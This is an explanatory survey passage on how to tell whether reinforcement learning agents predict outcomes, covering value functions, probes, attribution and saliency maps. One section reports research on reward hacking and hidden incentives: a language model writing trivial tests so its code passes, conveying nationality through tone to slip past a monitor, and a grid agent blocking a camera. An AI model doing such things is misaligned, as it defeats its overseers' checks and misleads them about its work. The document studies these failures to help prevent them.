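Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that no method can always deduce from an ordinary value function alone which outcome an agent expects. They prove this with a small counterexample that has no discounting. From the start, one action leads to state X and the other to state Y, and neither brings a reward. From either state the agent can finish with a reward of 2 or 1, but the end points beyond X are different from those beyond Y. The best plan through each state is worth 2, so the value of the start is 2 whichever way the agent will go, and an observer cannot tell from that value whether the agent will end up beyond X or beyond Y.

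Training a second system to guess an agent's future from its values fails for the same reason, since agents with identical values can have different futures. The example doesn't rule out simulation, though. An observer who has a map of the world and can see which action the agent takes in each state can run the agent forward and watch where it goes. Yau and colleagues reply that such a simulation shows what the agent will do in the test world, which may differ from what its training led it to predict. The proof also covers only the value function's outputs. A deep network may hold more information in its internal activations, which researchers have to read by other means.

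A policy can reveal a good deal if it works for many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as part of its input and succeeds nearly as often as possible. To find out how likely an action is to lead to a certain state, they offer the agent a choice between two bets about n attempts at that action. In one bet the state must follow at most k times, and in the other more than k times. The agent has to begin with a different action for each bet, so its first move shows which one it is pursuing. The value of k at which it switches gives an estimate of the probability. The error is at most

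√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ),

where P is the true probability, n is the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For an even chance, with n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.11 of the truth. For an agent that is good only at goals it must reach in a single step, they proved that no such method can recover anything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the main result to agents that act partly at random or cannot see the whole state, and showed that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough.

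These theorems do not contradict the argument of Yau and colleagues, because an ordinary value function is defined for one reward and cannot be given other goals. "Contain" also has a weak meaning here. The theorems prove that an outsider could calculate how the world works from the agent's choices, even if the agent never does.

### Forecasts built in for inspection

Yau and colleagues address this by recording the expected outcomes while the agent is learning its values. They keep a "belief map", H, alongside the table of action values, Q. H predicts discounted future visits to every combination of state and action. Each time Q-learning updates an entry of Q, their method updates the matching entry of H with the same step size and the same choice of next action. If Q and H both start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action, multiplying H by the rewards gives exactly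 Q throughout training, even while Q is still wrong.

This makes H useful for tracing mistakes. One blackjack agent, trained on a small, fixed set of recorded experience, stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust. A simulation with a fair deck would not have shown this, because the error was in what the agent had learned. H and Q match exactly only when they are stored as tables. Deep networks start from random weights, so H and Q disagree at first, and training brings them only approximately into line.

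Temporal Reward Decomposition, a method from Towers and colleagues, trains a network to predict when rewards will arrive. The network has one output for the expected reward at each of the next N steps and a last output for everything later, and the outputs add up to the action value. In the corridor, the outputs for stepping forward would be 1, 0, 0 at C, then 0, 0.9, 0 at B, and 0, 0, 0.81 at A. The first output is trained on the reward that arrives. Each later output is trained on the output for one step sooner at the next state, since a reward that is two steps away from B is three steps away from A. Towers and colleagues also tried training the network on the sum alone, as in ordinary Q-learning, and the separate outputs did not converge to the right rewards. Many different reward sequences have the same sum, so training on the sum does not correct errors in timing, even when the network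 has a separate output for each step.

To convert existing Atari agents, the researchers trained new networks on a million steps of recorded data, with the old agents as teachers, and then on four million steps of play. In one set of runs with N = 25, the converted agents scored 399 against the teachers' 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders, and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pac-Man. The converted agents had more training than their teachers, so the scores are evidence only that the change did little harm. Training was about 10% slower than for an ordinary agent.

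In Space Invaders, a network with N = 40 predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits a game where the player can only shoot now and then. The first two peaks, at 6 and 15 steps ahead, were sharp, while the third and fourth were spread over several steps. In the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers compared firing at once with doing nothing for a step. The two forecasts differed only in the slightly later reward after the pause, and then they merged. The action values alone would have shown a small gap but not that the delay caused it. Towers and colleagues also checked that the summed values stayed close to the teachers' values, but a forecast with the right total and the wrong timing would pass that check.

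*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that predicts events as well as rewards. For each of the next 30 steps, it estimates the probability of an event, such as a taxi picking up its passenger or running out of fuel. It first learns how often the event will happen within one step, two steps and so on, computing each estimate from the estimate for one fewer step at the following state. The difference between consecutive estimates gives the probability for a single step.

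The researchers applied this to a finished taxi policy, so it didn't affect the policy's performance. Each of the six event predictors took 5 million training steps, compared with 500,000 for the policy itself. In their version of the game, each move uses a unit of fuel, and the taxi has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the predictors forecast a pickup after four or five steps and a drop-off after nine or ten. With 9 units, they forecast a stop for fuel first and a pickup no earlier than step 18. The policy had learned a threshold between 9 and 10 units, which would be hard to spot in its action values.

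Ruggeri and colleagues could calculate the true probabilities in this small world and compare them with the forecasts. For actions the policy would choose, the typical error was about 0.02 or less, but the worst errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.28, depending on the event. For actions it would not choose, the worst error reached 0.78. The forecasts are therefore reliable on average, but least reliable for some of the "what if it had turned left?" questions they are supposed to answer.

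### Does the agent use the forecast?

An intervention on a forecast would show whether it affects the agent's actions. For these methods the answer follows from how the designers connected the parts:

| Forecast | What it predicts | Does altering it change the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Successor representation | Discounted visits to each state | It can, because the agent calculates values from it |
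| Distribution of returns | Probability of each total return | Only if the average changes, in agents that choose by the average |
| Belief map | Discounted visits to each state and action | No |
| Temporal Reward Decomposition | Expected reward at each step | Only if the sum changes |
| Temporal Policy Decomposition | Probability of an event at each step | No |

In Temporal Reward Decomposition, the agent acts on the sum of the predicted rewards, so the forecast affects its choices, but how that sum is divided across time steps does not. The agent would behave the same way if someone changed the outputs from 0, 0, 0.81 to 0.81, 0, 0. The forecast also comes from the converted agent, and the original network may have had nothing like it.

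Designers can build an agent that depends on richer predictions. Ruggeri and colleagues describe a design by Lin, Lam and Fern in which one part of the network predicts outcomes the designers chose, and a second part calculates the action value from those predictions alone, so a change in the predictions can change which action the agent chooses.

The belief map has no such influence, but it shares its training history with the values that drive the agent, and when both are stored as tables, it accounts for those values exactly. The link is weaker in Temporal Policy Decomposition, which learns from the outcomes of a finished policy. If applied to the corridor agent that consists only of three "forward" entries, it would correctly predict a reward on the third step from A, even though the agent itself contains no predictions.

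## How far ahead does the behaviour of trained agents reach?

A high score on a long task is poor evidence of foresight, because on many standard tasks an agent can find the best action even if it assumes that all its later actions will be random. Performance is still the most obvious evidence for most trained agents, since they have no built-in forecast that researchers can inspect.

### What a high score requires

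Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how hard 155 common benchmark tasks are for agents that explore at random. The tasks came from Atari games, Procgen (a set of computer-generated video games) and small grid mazes. All were deterministic, so the same action in the same state always had the same result. A program listed every state of each task, sometimes tens of millions, so the researchers could calculate exact action values instead of estimating them.

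They calculated these values for an agent that always acts at random. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and a fair coin deciding between moving and waiting, stepping forward from A has a value of 0.67 and waiting has a value of 0.55. Both values are lower than they would be for an agent that always steps forward, but stepping forward still ranks higher. An agent that takes the higher-valued action at every square will therefore walk straight to the exit. Choosing the action with the highest value under random play also gave an optimal policy in 104 of the 155 benchmark tasks. PPO, a widely used actor–critic method, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 tasks, including 80 of those 104. It failed in 36 of the 51 tasks where the simpler method failed.

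The shortcut fails when a good outcome takes several correct moves in a row. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 1, and another leads to a bridge with a reward of 5 at the far end. Crossing takes two steps, and at each step only one of three actions keeps the agent on the bridge. A random agent crosses one time in nine, so without discounting the bridge door has a value of 5/9, and an agent using the shortcut picks the other door. If the agent instead tries every sequence of two actions and assumes random behaviour only after that, choosing the bridge door and then a correct step has a value of 5/3, so it picks the bridge. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a very short search of this kind was enough in nearly all the benchmark tasks.

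Their *effective horizon* combines the length of the search with the amount of random play needed to estimate the values:

H = the smallest value of k + log_A(m), over all choices of k.

Here k is the number of steps the agent searches exhaustively, A is the number of available actions, and m is the number of random continuations it must sample for each sequence of k actions. A simple algorithm that works this way needs T²A^H steps of experience to solve a task of T steps. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, H is at most 10.2. A 50-step task with three actions could in the worst case take about 10²⁵ steps of experience, but PPO and a deep version of Q-learning each solved the Freeway task in under 1.5 million. Across the benchmark, estimates based on H predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO would find an optimal policy.

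Distant rewards can matter even when the effective horizon is short, because the random continuations run to the end of the task. In one of the paper's examples, each correct action earns a point but the agent receives all the points at the end, and the effective horizon is as short as if each point arrived immediately. The agent needs to know how its next action affects the final total, but it doesn't need to work out the actions in between. A high score on such a task is therefore good evidence that delayed reward has shaped the behaviour, but weak evidence of anything more sophisticated, such as planning. It isn't evidence against planning either, since a network might plan even where a simpler method would work.

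The exact results cover only deterministic tasks of 10 to 200 steps. They also leave out generalisation, which means using what worked in one state to act in similar ones. Exact calculation was impossible for seven full-length Atari games, so Laidlaw and colleagues ran their simple algorithm on them. It beat both PPO and deep Q-learning in two games, and at least one of them in three more.

### Changing the reward after training

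A more informative test is to change something after training and see whether the agent responds before it has had time to relearn. The reward-change test in the corridor works this way. Psychologists call their version *outcome devaluation*, and *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the usual design. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for another flavour. The experimenter then makes one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness somewhere else, and brings the animal back to the levers. Neither lever now delivers anything, so the animal cannot learn from new pellets which lever to avoid. If it prefers the lever for the unspoiled flavour, it must have learned which pellet each lever brings. A general loss of appetite would not explain the preference, because it would affect both levers.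 Animals usually pass early in training, but after long training they may keep pressing the lever for the spoiled flavour.

Neuroscientists also wanted a test they could repeat over hundreds of choices. In the *two-step task*, a subject first chooses between two buttons, left and right. The left button usually leads to a red room and the right button to a blue room, but on 30% of trials the chosen button leads to the other room. In each room the subject chooses between two more options, each of which pays out with a probability that drifts between 25% and 75%.

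The most informative trials are those in which the subject presses left, unexpectedly lands in the blue room and gets a reward there. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to press left again, because a reward followed that press. A subject that uses its knowledge of the connections becomes more likely to press right, because the blue room now looks better and the right button leads there more reliably. Researchers compare how often the subject repeats its first choice after each combination of room and reward.

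### A network that seemed to plan

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) tested a recurrent network on this task. Such a network carries information from one step to the next in its internal activity. At each step it received the latest observation, its previous action and its previous reward, and produced an action and a value estimate. The researchers trained it with a model-free actor–critic method on many related problems and then froze its weights.

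The network could still learn after its weights were frozen, but only through changes in its activity. When it faced two levers with unknown chances of giving a reward, it tried both and gradually came to choose the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for such problems. Reward training had produced a second learning process inside the network. In a task where the rewards changed, this process had a learning rate orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 that the researchers had used to train the weights.

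On the two-step task, the network behaved as if it were model-based. A reward after an unusual transition made the network more likely to switch buttons, and the errors in its value estimates matched those of a simulated planner better than those of a simulated model-free learner.

Three years earlier, however, Akam and colleagues had shown that elaborate habits can produce this pattern of choices. They simulated a simpler version of the task, in which each button leads to its usual room 80% of the time and each room has a single option. One room gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these rates occasionally swap.

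One habit, "reward-as-cue", has four rules. After a reward in the red room or no reward in the blue room, the agent presses left. After a reward in the blue room or no reward in the red room, it presses right. It therefore switches buttons when an unexpected trip to the blue room brings a reward, as a planner would, but it never works out where a button leads. Ordinary model-free learning can find these four rules.

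Akam and colleagues' "latent-state" agent estimates the probability that the red room is the better one, updates that estimate after every trial, and presses left when red is probably better. It earned as much as the planner, within the margin of error, and its choices looked very similar. The reward-as-cue agent is easier to detect because its choices depend only on the previous trial, whereas a planner's choices also reflect earlier ones. Akam and colleagues had to fit a model of each agent to the whole sequence of choices and compare the fits to distinguish the latent-state agent from the planner.

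Planning also brings little benefit in the original task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won a reward on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%, while random choices won on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports the same lack of benefit. In the simplified task, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%. Reward training on that task would therefore favour planning over simple model-free learning, but it would favour the latent-state habit just as much.

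In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) tested which of these a network learns. They trained one on a two-step task using the same general method as Wang and colleagues, and measured how its preference between the buttons shifted after each outcome. The shifts resembled those of an agent that infers which room is currently better, and differed from those of two model-based learners fitted to the same choices. The match was imperfect because the network's record of past trials slightly distorted its inference, but the latent-state explanation still fits this network better than planning does. The network has learned more about the world than which button was last rewarded, but it infers a fact about the present. The model it resembles uses a fixed rule to choose a button based on that fact.

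Experimenters can make these habits fail by occasionally swapping the connections, so that the left button usually leads to the blue room. A reward in the red room then no longer shows which button to press next. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* introduced this design for that reason. In principle, though, a network trained with such swaps could infer both which room is better and how the buttons are connected, and store the right button for each of the four combinations. Because an agent can learn a habit for any change that recurs during training, a convincing test needs a change the agent has never met. Such a change is easy to arrange in a corridor but much harder to arrange for a language model such as Llama, which researchers have also tested on a two-step task. Giving an agent extra thinking time helps some Sokoban agents,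 but it is no more conclusive as a test.

### Foraging over long distances

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built a survival game called ForageWorld to study whether an agent will set off for a place far out of sight, which a choice between two buttons cannot show. The grid has 96 × 96 squares, but the agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. It gets food from cows, found in patches. Eating depletes a patch for a while, so the agent has to leave and come back later. Lakes supply unlimited water, predators chase the agent when they see it, and sleep restores energy but leaves the agent unable to move. Every episode, or run of the game, has a new map.

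The reward at each step depends on four levels:

R = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)].

Each sign is 1 if the level is above 5, half its maximum, and −1 if it is below. The agent therefore gets 0.5 when all four levels are above half and −0.3 when all are below. It gets no reward for exploring, remembering a patch or going back to one.

The researchers trained recurrent networks with PPO for three billion steps, using a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 steps. Expert agents ate about once every 95 steps, so the consequences of choosing where to eat next fell largely within that horizon.

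Early in training, the agents stayed near their starting point. Later in training, when put on a new map, they first moved outward in widening loops, then began returning to patches they had already found, often by direct routes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed which patch an agent would go to, treating the point 50 steps before each meal as the moment of choice. Agents favoured patches they had visited more recently and where they had eaten less, seen more cows and met fewer predators. Agents without a recurrent memory did much worse, and some got stuck moving in small loops.

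This behaviour has a long reach, since the agent heads for food it cannot see. But everything in that list describes a patch's past, so an agent could make the same choices by following a rule such as "go back to a recent patch that had many cows and few predators", without predicting what it will find there. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the behaviour "planning-like", and the analysis of choices supports only that description.

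They also looked for predictions inside the network. They trained a linear probe on its 512 recurrent units to predict the agent's past and future positions relative to its starting point, using the first three-quarters of each episode for training and the rest for testing. The probe did better than chance for positions up to 50–100 steps into the past and future, and a single probe worked across many maps. This may be a forecast of where the agent is going.

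However, these agents were trained on a second objective as well as reward, which penalised the network for errors in reporting its current position relative to the start. When the researchers removed this objective, the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Reward training alone had therefore not produced any record of position that the probe could read, although a linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. Agents trained without the extra objective still explored and returned in much the same way. They performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones, so the position record was apparently useful over long distances.

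Even with the extra objective, the probe could succeed without the agent having a plan. An agent can travel only a limited distance in 50 steps, so a network that tracks its present position and heading already has information that helps predict where it will be. The study's baseline was the average distance an agent travels, which is easier to beat than a probe given the agent's present position and heading. However, the units that encoded past and future positions overlapped but differed more at longer intervals, which would be surprising if the probe were reading only the present position. Showing that the agent uses this information to choose its path would require intervening on those units.

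### How training sets the horizon

The discount factor γ limits how far ahead reward training reaches. The end of an episode is a sharper limit, because the return includes nothing that happens afterwards, whatever the value of γ.

But an agent's actions can have effects that outlast the episode. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger and colleagues, considers a system that recommends content and is judged on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The designers want it to become more accurate by getting better at prediction, but it could also do so by changing its users, for example by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in the data an algorithm will later face that is caused by its own predictions or behaviour.

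If each visit to the site is a separate episode, training does not reward the system for making tomorrow's users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when the learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist. They warn that changing the learning algorithm or training procedure can reveal it.

For example, a company might train ten copies of the system, each with its own group of users, and every month replace the worst copies with duplicates of the best. Each copy's training still stops at the end of a visit, but a copy that happens to have made its users more predictable will score well, and the company will duplicate it. The monthly selection therefore favours effects that last for weeks, even though no copy has to represent the next month. To establish how far the effects of training reach, researchers need to know how the developers choose which versions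 to keep, as well as γ and the length of an episode.

By keeping the incentive to change users hidden, designers can discourage every strategy that relies on manipulating users' preferences, including ones they have not thought of.

### Training agents to be short-sighted

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied a similar idea to *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They were concerned with hacks that take several steps, where an early action that looks harmless sets up a later one. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

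r(s, a) + γV(s′).

MONA drops the second term, as if γ were 0, and adds an overseer's approval:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

The approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. In the corridor, an overseer could approve of stepping forward from A. The agent would learn to set off because the overseer had looked ahead, although the reward at the exit played no part in training that step.

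Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In two of them, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash took two steps per episode. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also trained the first. The comparison therefore directly tests whether later reward shapes earlier behaviour.

In the programming task, the model first wrote tests for a piece of code and received a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote the code and received a reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

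In the loan task, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, in one example describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without that information.

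The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. Each box pushed in earns a reward of 1, and each step costs 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push two boxes into the hole. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but it still succeeded without blocking the camera over a range of horizons.

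The Camera Dropbox agent was only a table of values computed from the rules of the game. All the looking ahead happened during training, and the finished agent just looked up the result, even when it tampered with a camera many steps before the payoff in a way that looks like scheming. Similarly, the language-model experiments show that reward for the second step shaped the first, but not that the model represented an easier second step while it was writing trivial tests.

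MONA stops preventing reward hacking if the approval depends on real outcomes. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened when a frozen model made the final decision. The hacking came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model. For MONA to work, the overseer has to judge whether an action seems like a good idea without checking how it turned out.

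MONA prevents an agent from learning harmful strategies that the overseer cannot understand, but it also prevents the agent from learning brilliant ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a mistake, and an overseer would probably not have approved of it. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They developed it for future systems whose strategies people may be unable to check.

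A practical overseer would also have to be a person or a trained model rather than a perfect judge. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested trained models in this role. In the data released with the original study, neural-network agents hacked in 91.5% of cases under ordinary PPO. With MONA and perfect approval, they never hacked and did the intended task in 99.9% of cases. Heath replaced the perfect approval with classifiers that had learned to recognise intended and hacking behaviour. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of cases. Its training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may have learned too little to do either, and the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

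MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. And a short training horizon limits only the incentives that reward training adds. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained to predict just the next token, a word or piece of a word, can still write coherent paragraphs. In one run of their loan experiment, they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. Under ordinary training, the model still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it through tone. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality, and that this affected which strategies it tried.

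## How can predictions inside a trained network be read and checked?

Behaviour alone rarely shows whether an agent acts on a prediction, so researchers also examine the network itself. Some of their tools can detect a prediction even if the network never uses it.

### Reading the critic

The simplest method is to record a run and plot the critic's output at every step. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) does this for an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, and gains or loses 0.1 with each point of health. In one run, the critic's output started high and fell to nearly zero by step 300, when the agent had almost every achievement. It rose briefly around step 610, when the agent found a diamond.

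The next step is to compare the critic's estimates with the returns that followed, because a curve can look sensible and still be wrong. Luck affects the return from any single run, so researchers can collect every state that the critic valued between, say, 0.90 and 0.92, and check that the average return from those states was about 0.91. The runs must come from the policy whose returns the critic predicts. Good agreement shows that the estimates are accurate on average, but it does not show which parts of the input produce them, and an average can hide brief errors.

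Researchers can find out what affects the critic's output by changing one part of the input and holding the rest fixed. The Crafter agent has no memory, so Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic estimated progress from the agent's inventory. They took one early and one late observation from each of 10,000 runs and swapped their inventories. In 89.1% of the pairs, both observations had a lower value with the late inventory than with the early one.

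They also tested whether the critic had learned that collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They took 3,483 states in which the agent was about to collect a diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% expected from random ranking. In a similar test with iron and a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%. The critic also gave a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, a higher value than an unripe one in 99.31% of cases.

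So the critic's output depends on the right combinations of objects. Naderi and colleagues call this an implicit world model, but a learned rule that a diamond plus a pickaxe means reward would pass the same test without representing how the game changes from step to step. The method also works poorly for common resources. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, but adding one to a scene with stone usually lowered the value because the effect of a fuller inventory was stronger.

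None of these tests involves the actor. The agent walked into lava at the end of 69% of the 10,000 runs, and in about 72% of those cases the critic's value estimate was negative just before. Naderi and colleagues suggest that the agent recognised that it would soon lose health and chose to end the run. The rewards make this plausible, because lava ends the run without a penalty while starving carries a penalty of 0.1 per point of health. An agent trained with an extra penalty of 2 for dying no longer walked into lava. But this shows only that reward shaped the behaviour, since the actor could have learned to enter lava without using the critic's negative estimate.

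### Attribution in CoinRun

In 2020 Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied in detail how one critic computed its values. Their agent played CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, in which it has to dodge enemies, buzzsaws and lava to collect a coin at the end. The coin is the only reward, so the value is the discounted chance of finishing the level, with γ = 0.999.

The network received a single image at each step and had no memory. After about two billion steps of training with PPO, it failed about one level in 200. Some failures were easy to explain from the recordings. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and by the time the saw reappeared, the agent was already in the air and could not avoid it.

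To find out which objects raised or lowered the value, the researchers used *attribution*, which divides a network's output among the parts that contributed to it. They applied it to a hidden layer. Their method, integrated gradients, starts with all of the layer's activations at zero and scales them up together to their actual sizes. Along the way it adds up how much each activation changes the value:

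attribution of aᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂V/∂aᵢ(ta) dt.

Here a is the full set of activations and t is the fraction of their actual size. The attributions add up to the difference between the actual value and the value with the layer at zero. The researchers then grouped parts of the layer that tended to contribute together and labelled each group by looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly, using labels such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left". Coins usually raised the value and enemies lowered it.

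The method also exposed mistakes. The researchers searched for steps where the outcome was much better or worse than the critic had estimated, using a weighted sum of the TD errors from that step onward. At one step, the value jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent itself, crouching in grey-blue against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. Each error lasted a single step and did not affect the agent's actions. Comparing average values with average returns would almost certainly not have revealed them.

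Attribution cannot always divide credit correctly between things that appear together. Hilton and colleagues give the example of coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of a level. If the value should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The predictions would be almost the same, but in the second case attribution would show the wall lowering the value.

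They therefore tested their labels by editing the network. If v is the direction in the layer's activations that corresponds to buzzsaws, the edit replaces each set of activations x at the input to the next layer with

x − (v·x / ‖v‖²) v,

which removes the part of x that lies along v. They made a second edit for enemies moving left, and ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels.

| Version | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
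|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit had the predicted effect and little other effect, which is good evidence that the network used that direction to avoid buzzsaws. Truly invisible buzzsaws caused far more failures than the edit did (last row), so the network also had other ways to detect them. The edited layer feeds both the actor and the critic, so the edit doesn't show whether the agent avoids buzzsaws because its value estimate falls or because the actor uses the buzzsaw signal directly.

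Hilton and colleagues trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels and found more readable features in those trained on more levels. Two researchers judged whether each network's features made sense, and on average they accepted about 20% at 100 levels and 84% at 100,000. The networks trained on 100 levels completed about 63% of new levels, compared with 99% for those trained on 100,000. In one network trained on 100 levels, the predicted value rose smoothly throughout a level and the features picked out irrelevant background objects, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped scoring once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues called the link between varied training and readable features "highly unproven".

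### Heat maps as hypotheses

Many studies of game-playing agents interpret saliency maps without testing those interpretations. A *saliency map* is a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One way to make one is to blur each small patch in turn and measure how much the output changes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used such maps as evidence, but only three of the claims came with a further experiment.

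Atrey and colleagues tested some typical claims. In Breakout, an agent bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and it often opens a tunnel through the wall. One claim is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, because saliency maps highlight them. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways and changed nothing else. The highlighting weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right, so it depended on location and not just on the tunnel. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the score on the screen. When the researchers froze, randomised or reversed the score, the agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the highlighting hardly changed. Moving enemies closer to the player also had almost no effect on how strongly the map highlighted the enemies.

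A more basic test is to scramble the network's weights. Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this with image classifiers in 2018 and found that many aspects of the saliency maps stayed the same, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). A map that stays the same reflects the picture more than anything the network has learned. Saliency maps are useful for suggesting what to test, but most of the 46 claims lacked a test such as the weight edits in CoinRun.

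*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five agents on ten CoinRun levels, using attribution maps among other methods. Ten levels is far below the number at which Hilton and colleagues began to find readable features. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) describes a network built so that researchers can analyse its weights directly. The network performed as well as a standard one on four games from Procgen, which includes a later version of CoinRun. Its design makes new agents easier to inspect but doesn't help with existing ones.

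### Probes and the search for value in Pong

The corridor shows how a probe can predict value from the activations of an actor that does not represent it. Suppose the actor has three internal units, one that switches on in each square. A researcher trains a linear probe, which multiplies each unit's activation by a weight and adds up the results, to reproduce the critic's values. The probe learns the weights 0.81, 0.9 and 1 and predicts the values perfectly. But the actor represents only the agent's position, and the values are stored in the probe's weights, which were learned from the critic.

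Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value in agents that had learned Pong by playing against each other. They mainly studied an agent with separate networks for the actor and the critic. Their supervised probes learned to reproduce the critic's outputs. They also trained an unsupervised probe, which used no such labels. It relied on the fact that one player's gain in Pong is the other's loss, so if a situation is worth v to one player, it should be worth −v to the other. They recorded each moment from both players' viewpoints, s and s′, and trained the probe f to minimise

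(f(s) + f(s′))² + α[ (1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)² ].

The first term penalises the probe if the two outputs do not cancel out. The second, weighted by α, penalises outputs near zero, because otherwise the probe could succeed by always giving 0.

The unsupervised probe found something like value in the late layers of the critic. In the actor's network, it instead picked up the side the ball was on and the side it was moving toward, and only a supervised probe found value there.

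The formula helps explain this. A probe that outputs 1 when the ball is on one player's side and −1 when it is on the other's has a loss of zero. If the true values are 0.2 and −0.2, a probe that outputs those values has a loss of 1.28α. Minimizing the loss therefore favors a probe that detects a simple fact about the ball over one that gives a graded estimate of who will win.

The supervised result is weak evidence too, because the actor must represent the positions of the ball and paddles, and a probe trained on the critic's outputs can learn to compute a value from those positions. Dumas and colleagues describe their work as an initial exploration. They did not measure how closely the probes matched the critic or the actual returns, and the critic gave mostly even values until the ball had passed a paddle. One reader suggested moving the paddle so that it misses the ball by an increasing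 distance, to check whether the probe's output changes as expected reward should.

Value can also become readable in an actor because of the situations the agent visits. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared Procgen agents whose actor and critic share features with agents whose actor and critic are separate. The separate actor's features contained 37% more information about future return, even though nothing trained them to predict it. The critic's estimates affect how the actor learns, and so which situations the agent visits, and the images from those situations contained more information about return. The share of this information kept by the actor's features did not change significantly, so the actor had not become better at extracting value.

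### Controls for probes

A sound study needs at least four checks:

| Check | What researchers do | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
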